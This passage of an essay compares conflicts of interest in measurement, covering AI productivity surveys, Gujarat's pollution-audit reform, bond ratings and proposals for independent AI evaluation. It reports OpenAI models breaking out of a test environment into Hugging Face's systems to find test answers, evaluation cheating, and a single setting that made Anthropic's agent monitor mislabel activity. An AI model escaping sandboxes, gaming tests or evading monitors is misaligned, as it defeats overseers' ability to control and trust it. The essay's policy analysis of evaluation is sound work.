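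METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead of individual users, who may be more biased. That makes sense for a manager who sees the finished work and has no stake in the tool, but not for the head of the AI programme, who does have a stake in it.

Large estimates also come from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% increase in productivity, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Amazon reported a median gain of 4.5 times in its internal pilots, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer who works mostly on Kiro. Liguori had felt an improvement of only 10% to 20% from earlier AI tools. Each company was measuring its own use of tools it sells, which gives it a reason to prefer a high figure. But there is no evidence that either company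 inflated one, and agents may have helped far more than the earlier tools.

Better-controlled studies have found gains too. Becker and colleagues summarise earlier research on real programming work, including two randomised trials, in which AI raised output by 14% to 51%. But the studies measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review). AI can increase all of these without more work getting done, so although the increases in the trials were real, the trials can't show how much of the extra output was useful.

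Developers also have to review the extra code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. The companies may still have benefited overall. If review time triples from one hour a week to three, a developer who saves five hours of coding is still ahead. The data are also observational, so other changes may have contributed. But the person who saves the time may not be the one who does the extra reviewing, and a survey of enthusiastic users could easily miss that added work.

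Company profits should reflect such costs and the price of the tools. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Eighty percent of respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their company's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

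Both figures are self-reported. Almost three-quarters of the people who answered the question about their own productivity were executives or senior managers, and they could be wrong about profits too. The gap also doesn't prove that the individual gains are imaginary. Employees may use the time they save to do less important work, or competition may pass the benefit on to customers. A 1% effect may also be too small to detect among the other things that change a company's profits in a year.

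McKinsey advises companies on how to reorganise around AI, so it has an interest in these results as well. It can use low profits to sell advice on using AI better, even though high profits would do more to help sell AI itself. Tinkoff, a senior partner, responds to the gap by urging business leaders to rethink whole workflows "at speed and at scale". The survey finds that companies reporting large benefits are more likely to have done this, but it can't show that the redesigned workflows caused the benefits, because these companies may simply be better managed.

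### How a company could test its own tools

Controlling the licences gives a company one advantage over METR. If 1,000 employees want an AI tool, the company could pick 500 at random to get licences now and give the rest theirs in six months. It can compare the two similar groups during those six months, and the wait is easier to defend because everyone eventually gets the tool.

The company should decide what to compare before the draw. For programmers, lines of code would be a poor measure. The company could instead take a list of requests customers have already made and measure how long each takes to complete, including the time colleagues spend reviewing the work and fixing faults over the next three months. Somebody outside the AI programme should analyse the results and send them straight to the finance chief. If the programme's manager controls the test, she may never start it, just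 as eBay's staff ignored the first proposal to switch off its advertisements.

The number of people the test needs depends largely on the tool's price. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month and produces work worth the same amount, and the standard deviation of output across developers is 40% of the average. Let *g* be the percentage gain in output that would just cover the tool's cost. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain, each group needs about 2 × (2.8 × 40% / *g*)² developers.

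| AI cost per developer per month | Gain that covers the cost | Developers needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.3% | 28,000 |
| $1,500 | 10% | 500 |
| $7,500 | 50% | 20 |

The $200 is Wang's example, and the $7,500 matches Huang's advice to spend half an engineer's pay on tokens. A company with 1,000 developers can't use this kind of test to find out whether a $200 licence pays for itself, so it shouldn't cancel the licences just because a test finds no clear effect. But if it spends as much as Huang suggests, even a small test should show whether the spending pays for itself. Records of each developer's earlier output would make the test more precise.

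Some people with licences won't use them, and some people without licences will use AI through their own accounts. If 70% of those with licences and 30% of those without use AI, the difference in outcomes between the groups will be only 40% of the tool's true effect. To detect it, the company would need about 3,100 people instead of 500.

The groups can also affect each other. If developers with AI produce more code for colleagues without AI to review, those colleagues will have less time for their own work. This will slow down the control group and make the tool look better than it is. The company can reduce this problem by giving licences to whole teams at random, but the result will be less precise because there will be fewer independent units to compare.

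Taking AI away from people who already rely on it is harder to justify, and the results may reflect the disruption as much as the tool's benefit. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. With these employees, a company could instead test the amount of AI by randomly giving some teams a larger token budget or a more expensive model. Companies that are introducing caps could do this at little extra cost by choosing at random which teams to cap first. They could then see whether the uncapped teams delivered enough extra work to pay for their tokens.

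## Changing who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

A company can run a trial of its own AI tools, but a pollution regulator or a bond investor usually has to rely on a measurer hired by someone else. The strongest evidence on the effects of changing who hires the measurer comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The factories there correspond to the sellers, their auditors to the measurers, and the people who lived with the pollution to the final payers.

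### Readings just below the limit

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. As safeguards, the court barred auditing firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

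*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit results unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories paid 24,000 on average, and some people said 10,000 would buy a report. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

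The economists had engineering colleges repeat the measurements at the same chimneys and drains to see what the auditors were leaving out. The table compares the two sets of readings for particulates (soot and dust) at factories under the old system.

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

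If the factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, the repeat measurements would have clustered just below the limit too, but they didn't. The auditors also reported readings slightly under the limit for some very clean factories, probably because writing down such a figure was cheaper than measuring properly. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory complied.

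### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the economists put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

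False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

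Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together, but most of it was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was small enough that it could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules affect the size of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

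Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, since an honest report put a very dirty factory at much greater risk of severe penalties than one slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

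Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including how much harm each unit of pollution does. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

### Paying, choosing and rechecking

The first three changes reached the same factories at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. Testing each one separately would have required many more factories. The changes also probably depend on each other.

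If the council pays the surveyor who checks the insulated schools but the insulation company still picks him, he will want a reputation for generous certificates so that he gets picked again. If the council picks him at random but nobody rechecks his figures, he can invent them and keep his fee, or ask the company for a bribe. If the council rechecks his work but the company still picks and pays him, strict surveyors will keep losing business to lenient ones unless the penalties are severe.

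Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors take real readings. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to take real ones. On average, he would have earned more by continuing to invent them.

The accuracy bonus offers some separate evidence because it started a year later. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor with ten factories could lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top group to the bottom. Reported pollution had been gradually falling at the factories under the new rules, presumably because they were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these factories jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation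 relative to the other factories.

That timing suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the economists did not randomise it. They also reallocated the auditors at the start of the same year. And they showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which could by itself have made some of them more careful.

### What became of the reform

The board approved a revised scheme in 2012 and issued it in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor an official can choose one. The factory pays the auditor a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules as "key components" of the tested system. It lists random assignment and double-checking, but not the bonus.

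The change was easier because people agreed that the old system had failed. Factories had even asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board never acted on them.

3ie and the economists' research network, J-PAL, both have an interest in the reform's success, and neither gives later figures on the auditors' accuracy. *Other important issues*, by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, is less flattering. It examines audit reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019, and some of the air readings in those reports didn't match the board's own inspections or the continuous monitors. The reports weren't public, and the board hadn't pursued auditors who left out required data.

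The mismatches don't prove that anyone cheated, because emissions vary from day to day and the national auditor doesn't report how large the mismatches were or in which direction they went. The 26 sites also included power stations, steelworks and refineries, unlike the small and medium-sized factories in the experiment. Still, the board was clearly short of people to act on the auditors' findings. Permits under three main pollution laws more than tripled in 12 years, while the number of samples the board analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018, the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

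Other governments have copied different parts of the package. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) in eastern India decided to randomly select and pay the auditors of a middle category of polluting industries. In return for an annual audit, it exempted those factories from routine inspections, which removed one way to check the auditors' accuracy.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks |
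|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The factory | The factory | Rarely anyone |
| The experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| Gujarat's 2015 scheme | Software, at random | The factory, at a fixed price | Academic auditors |
| Odisha's 2017 order | The regulator, at random | The regulator | The regulator drops its routine inspections |

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and bar auditors from having financial ties to the businesses they audit. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, auditors' duties also include audits that businesses commission, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The ministry put the National Productivity Council in charge of the system in March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment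 Audit Designated Agency*. In late May, the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the fees. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that almost half of the 11,562 posts in India's state pollution boards were vacant. An honest report of a violation won't achieve much if nobody has time to follow it up.

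### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. A company that sells bonds, the issuer, pays less interest if its grade is higher. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

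*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this overlap to study how the fees affected grades. While S&P charged investors, it graded the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, since it should have raised Moody's grades too.

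S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

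We would expect that pattern if fees influenced the grades. But Moody's grades aren't necessarily accurate, and Moody's was already charging issuers. The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not whether its earlier grades had been too harsh.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports the more favorable interpretation. It found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to the ratings of agencies that investors paid. Perhaps issuers that pay for a rating also give the agency more information. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if S&P had underrated some bonds before 1974.

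Evidence from the years before the 2008 financial crisis is less favorable to the agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal monitoring team assessed the debt more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

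### Investors who want a generous grade

Having investors pay for ratings might not stop inflation, because some investors want high grades too. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) explain in *The Value of Ratings* that regulations and investment mandates tie many investors' choices to ratings, so a grade can change the demand for a bond even if it contains no information about risk.

Suppose a pension fund may buy only bonds rated A or better. One bond deserves its A and pays 5%. Another deserves a B, but an agency has rated it A, and it pays 5.5% because investors suspect the rating is too high. On $100 million, the second bond earns an extra $500,000 a year. A fund manager who buys it follows the rules and reports a better return, while the pensioners bear a risk that the rules were meant to exclude. Like the marketing manager who defends an advertising channel, the fund manager gains from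 a flattering number, and other people bear the loss if it is wrong.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor paying for them. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice the bias. The bias could go either way, since an investor who already owns a bond would like a high grade, while one who has bet against it would like a low one. The experiment doesn't measure how far regulated investors have actually pushed grades up. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop around for high grades, but argues that stopping them from choosing and paying the agencies would not make the grades accurate.

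American reforms from 2008 onwards changed the terms of payment for credit ratings, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required upfront payment. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to please the issuer on the current job, but the issuer decides who gets the next one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate, but Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes income from such services as a continuing source of conflict.

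### What AI tests have and lack

Gujarat's reform relied on pollution readings that a second team could check by returning to the same chimney within days. Nobody can check a credit rating this way. A default may come years later, and a single default doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because even a bond with a 1% chance of default sometimes defaults.

Some AI tests can be repeated, like a measurement of pollution from a chimney. If a developer reports that a model solved 70% of a benchmark, another tester can run the same model on the same problems, provided the developer supplies the same version and settings. That condition can easily fail, as it did with OpenAI's o3. Other claims are forecasts, more like credit ratings. An evaluator might judge that a model is unlikely to deceive its users or help cause a catastrophe, and repeating the test may only reproduce its faults. The result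 can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

The reform also needed somebody with the power to assign auditors. Gujarat's board was backed by a court order and could draw on dozens of auditing firms. AI developers generally choose their own evaluators, and even Illinois's new law requires them to hire an auditor rather than accept an assigned one. Developers might still choose their evaluators even if a pooled fund paid for the assessments. Random assignment would also be harder because there are only a handful of specialised evaluators, and some could take weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors must first learn a client's business, which might also suit AI.

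Finally, an inaccurate auditor in Gujarat earned less and risked being struck off, and a very dirty factory risked losing its electricity. An AI evaluator who is too lenient may damage its reputation, but it usually has no licence that could be revoked. The published accounts of outside evaluations don't record any case of a bad result stopping a developer's release. A more honest report might still warn customers, but a developer that expects no penalty has little reason to change its plans, like the Gujarati factories that were only slightly over the limit.

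## Proposed rules for independent AI evaluation

Gujarat changed who chose its auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, all at once. Proposals for AI evaluation, most of them still untried, would make similar changes and add some that a pollution regulator didn't need, such as giving evaluators desks in the developer's offices.

### Payment: a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

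Developers could easily afford this, but they could also stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to provide the initial funding, and a developer that disliked a report could skip its next contribution. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board will eventually close unless Meta keeps adding to the trust.

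*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* discusses this example and therefore proposes a law that would make developers pay for evaluations in advance. American companies already pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their financial auditors. Under the proposal, an administrator that neither developers nor evaluators control would set aside part of the money for repeat tests, and neither group could veto those tests. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would not pay them extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

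This removes a reason to be lenient but, unlike Gujarat's bonus, doesn't reward accuracy. The paper instead proposes that an oversight body review some evaluations at random, along with the most important ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions weren't supported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense and might lose future assignments.

A fund also leaves developers in control of early access, which may matter more to an evaluator than the fee. And if the fund becomes the only customer for evaluations, evaluators will be careful not to offend its administrator.

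### Choice and tenure: assignment, rotation and cooling-off

Under the same proposal, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids, compare the prices of the rest and rotate the work when several evaluators qualified. The developer could object to an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Bidding suits a field in which evaluators have different skills, but it gives the committee far more discretion than a random draw like Gujarat's would, so developers would have a stronger reason to influence the committee.

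Koivula and Tlaie also propose replacing an evaluator after it has worked with one developer for a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that each replacement has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Rotation also achieves little if there are few evaluators. If only three organisations can assess a developer and one has a conflict of interest, the other two will alternate, each knowing that it will return to the same developer.

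Cooling-off periods stop evaluators from moving straight to a job with a company they have assessed. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods in both directions, so people leaving a developer would also have to wait before auditing. These periods can cost both evaluators and their employers money. If a developer would double an evaluator's $250,000 salary, a year's delay costs her $250,000, and she may want higher pay from her current employer to accept that condition.

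Banning everyone with past ties to developers would exclude much of the available talent, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* puts more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard, since it made advice worse in some of the experiments on one-time interactions.

### Disclosure and editorial control

The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites the forum's conditions that evaluators working inside developers should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met the condition on editorial control, because OpenAI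 had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

An evaluator with full editorial control could still let the developer read the report in advance, correct factual errors and remove sensitive information. The evaluator would then state whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers be able to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the category most open to abuse, because evidence that a product is unsafe usually hurts its sales.

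*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public learned when the assessment took place and what it was for. This is better than complete secrecy because readers could see that a report was missing. But the developer could still publish good reports and block bad ones.

Readers also need to know how far an evaluator relied on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the developer and can mainly judge particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors could rule out significant deception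 by the developer only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, for instance after the developer changed the model.

The main danger is that customers will treat any level on the scale as approval, as advertisers could easily do with the Media Rating Council's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they would benefit from demand for them. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and they rate even the best current audits at its lowest level.

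### Access: evaluators inside the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to their test, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). External tests of a finished model would probably not have revealed this weakness.

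In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's. They can test internal systems, question staff and read documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR did the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to examine it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

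After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had to delegate much of this work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. Even embedded evaluators depend on the developer for access, and these evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

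Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with continuing access, company laptops and desks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and serious concerns going to the developer's board. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out.

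An evaluator who eats lunch with the developer's engineers every day may start to see problems as they do, or may not want to embarrass them. Other industries accept this risk. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Rotation and cooling-off periods can reduce the risk, and colleagues who work elsewhere can review the embedded team's findings. But the longer evaluators stay, the more they learn and the more likely they are to befriend the engineers, so no rotation schedule can maximize both their knowledge and their independence.

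*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* is more sceptical, calling the arrangement an early sign of capture, in which the evaluators come to serve the developers. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation, and disagreements over publishing findings have already arisen. The developers also define the evaluators' job. Evaluators who work only inside a few AI companies may become very good at answering those companies' questions, while schools and employers learn little about how the models work for them.

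### Licensing: a refusal to answer is not a pass

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies of experts that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. A separate oversight body would license each IVO for particular kinds of work, so an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors couldn't automatically assess hacking tools. The paper also proposes barring IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked fraud at the energy company Enron, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron.

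The proposal's most useful rule would have an IVO disclose the checks it couldn't make. Suppose an IVO plans ten checks, the developer withholds the records needed for three, and the model passes the other seven. A careless report could give the score as seven out of seven. The IVO would instead list the three missing checks, and could conclude that there was not enough evidence. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and could require the developer to hand over the records or accept an alternative.

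The rule stops a developer from getting a pass by hiding bad results, but it doesn't ensure that a finding of "insufficient evidence" has consequences for the developer. Under the proposal, an IVO's findings are evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and customers decide what to do about them. If they treat an incomplete assessment like a pass, a developer with bad results will still withhold the records.

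Each finding would cover only the version and use that the IVO had tested. This is sensible but expensive, because leading developers release a new model about every two months and would each need about six full assessments a year. The cost would be lower if evaluators could limit most assessments to what had changed.

California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for independent verification organisation (IVO) status, but developers don't have to use one. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five IVOs, and a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to seek verification and, if they can choose their verifier, to prefer a lenient one.

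### Test design: a private benchmark drawn at random

A developer can also inflate a score without influencing the evaluator, by concentrating on whatever the test covers. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies this as a game between one evaluator and one developer. Society needs models to do many tasks, but the evaluator can test only some of them, and the developer may know of others. The evaluator first announces how it will choose the test. The developer then trains its model, and the evaluator draws the test and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants a model that does well on everything society needs.

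In this invented example, there are ten equally important topics, and an untrained model scores 40% on each. The developer can prepare the model for two topics, raising its score on both to 90%, or spend the same money on general training that raises its score on all ten to 55%. The evaluator has questions on only five topics, but the developer doesn't know this at first.

| Test | Expected score after preparing two topics | Expected score after general training | Developer's choice | Resulting average on all ten topics |
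|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator announces two topics | 90% | 55% | Two topics | 50% |
| Random draw, and the developer thinks any of the ten could come up | 50% | 55% | General training | 55% |
| Random draw, after the developer learns that only five ever come up | 60% | 55% | Two of the five | 50% |
| Random draw, after the evaluator adds two new topics and the developer knows all seven | 54% | 55% | General training | 55% |

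If the evaluator announces the test topics in advance, it publishes a score of 90% for a model that averages 50% across all topics. Drawing the topics at random removes the developer's reason to specialise. This works even though the evaluator can test only half the topics, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

Truong and colleagues prove that no announced test can guarantee the best model for society if the evaluator is unaware of some relevant tasks. If the test is instead one task drawn at random, the developer does best by training for the mix of tasks it thinks might come up. If that mix matches what society needs, the developer will build the best model for society. Otherwise, the loss is at most 4*B* × *D*, where *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task and *D* is the share of the developer's mix that would have to change to match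 society's. If *D* is 10%, the bound is 40% of *B*, so the guarantee is strong only when the developer's mix is close to society's.

A test on one task is also very noisy. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is 20 points with one task and 5 with sixteen. But a sixteen-task test reveals more of the evaluator's possible tasks. If there are 400 of them, using sixteen per round instead of one makes the upper limit on the loss after ten rounds nearly 12 times as high.

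The evaluator can offset this leakage by finding gaps in its coverage, for example through users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill them. The faster it adds tasks, the more it can safely use per round. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. The developer's model drifted steadily further from what society needed when no tasks were added, but when they were, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which is how many public benchmarks work. One well-known collection, HELM, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

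The model describes the incentives well, but a developer may correctly guess how little the evaluator can test. Developers could also learn the mix much faster if the evaluator sold them private practice tests, as Arena does. A secret test is also harder for outsiders to check, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. An evaluator could publish tasks once it had stopped using them, which would let outsiders check its past work without helping developers prepare for the next round.

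### What the law requires

Several laws mention outside evaluation, but some only require developers to describe what they do about it.

| Law or proposal | Duty concerning outside evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions | In effect, but companies choose whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they use third parties | In force since January 2026 |
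| New York's RAISE Act | Similar transparency rules, with no compulsory audit | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Annual audits for large developers, plus assessments by licensed IVOs for the largest | Before a House committee |

Developers can use the European Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, and requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory can skip this if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a developer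 that would rather avoid external evaluation benefits from the shortage.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could comply with both rules without an outside evaluation. IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies compulsory independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and similar laws in California and New York. Illinois requires the auditors to be financially independent of the developers.

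The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

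Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes two separate checks in the bill. An auditor certifies that a large developer follows its own published safety framework. For a very large developer, a licensed IVO also judges whether following that framework would reduce catastrophic risk enough. Without the second check, a developer could write a weak framework and pass every audit.

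The bill would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose the auditor. Licensed IVOs would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing.

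The standard is hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths, and two honest IVOs could reach very different conclusions.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, and would stop states from passing new laws on third-party auditing of such developers. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass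 it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Expertise, secrecy, cost and capture

Critics of compulsory evaluation doubt that there are enough people to do it. Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo Research, security companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but lack a system that requires and rewards its use. Both advocate IVOs, and Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes them. Whether they are right depends on how much work the law creates. Suppose five very large developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes ten people three months. That would require 25 full-time evaluators, which seems achievable. But at the same effort per assessment, assessing 1,000 AI products once a year would require 2,500 evaluators.

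Another problem is that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and think about risk in similar ways. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends training programmes and teams that include experts in the settings where people use AI. It also suggests adding test cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, as some forensic laboratories do. Someone could plant a known fault in a system and see who reports it, which would give AI evaluation a check closer to Gujarat's rechecks.

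Developers have legitimate secrets, including how they train their models. On-site work can protect these better than remote access, since evaluators can use company computers and leave their notes behind. A court might still force the disclosure of an evaluator's report, as one did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A developer may worry that a candid assessment will help people sue it. This is also a reason to make assessments compulsory, since under a voluntary system a developer that agrees to one could be worse off than a competitor that refuses.

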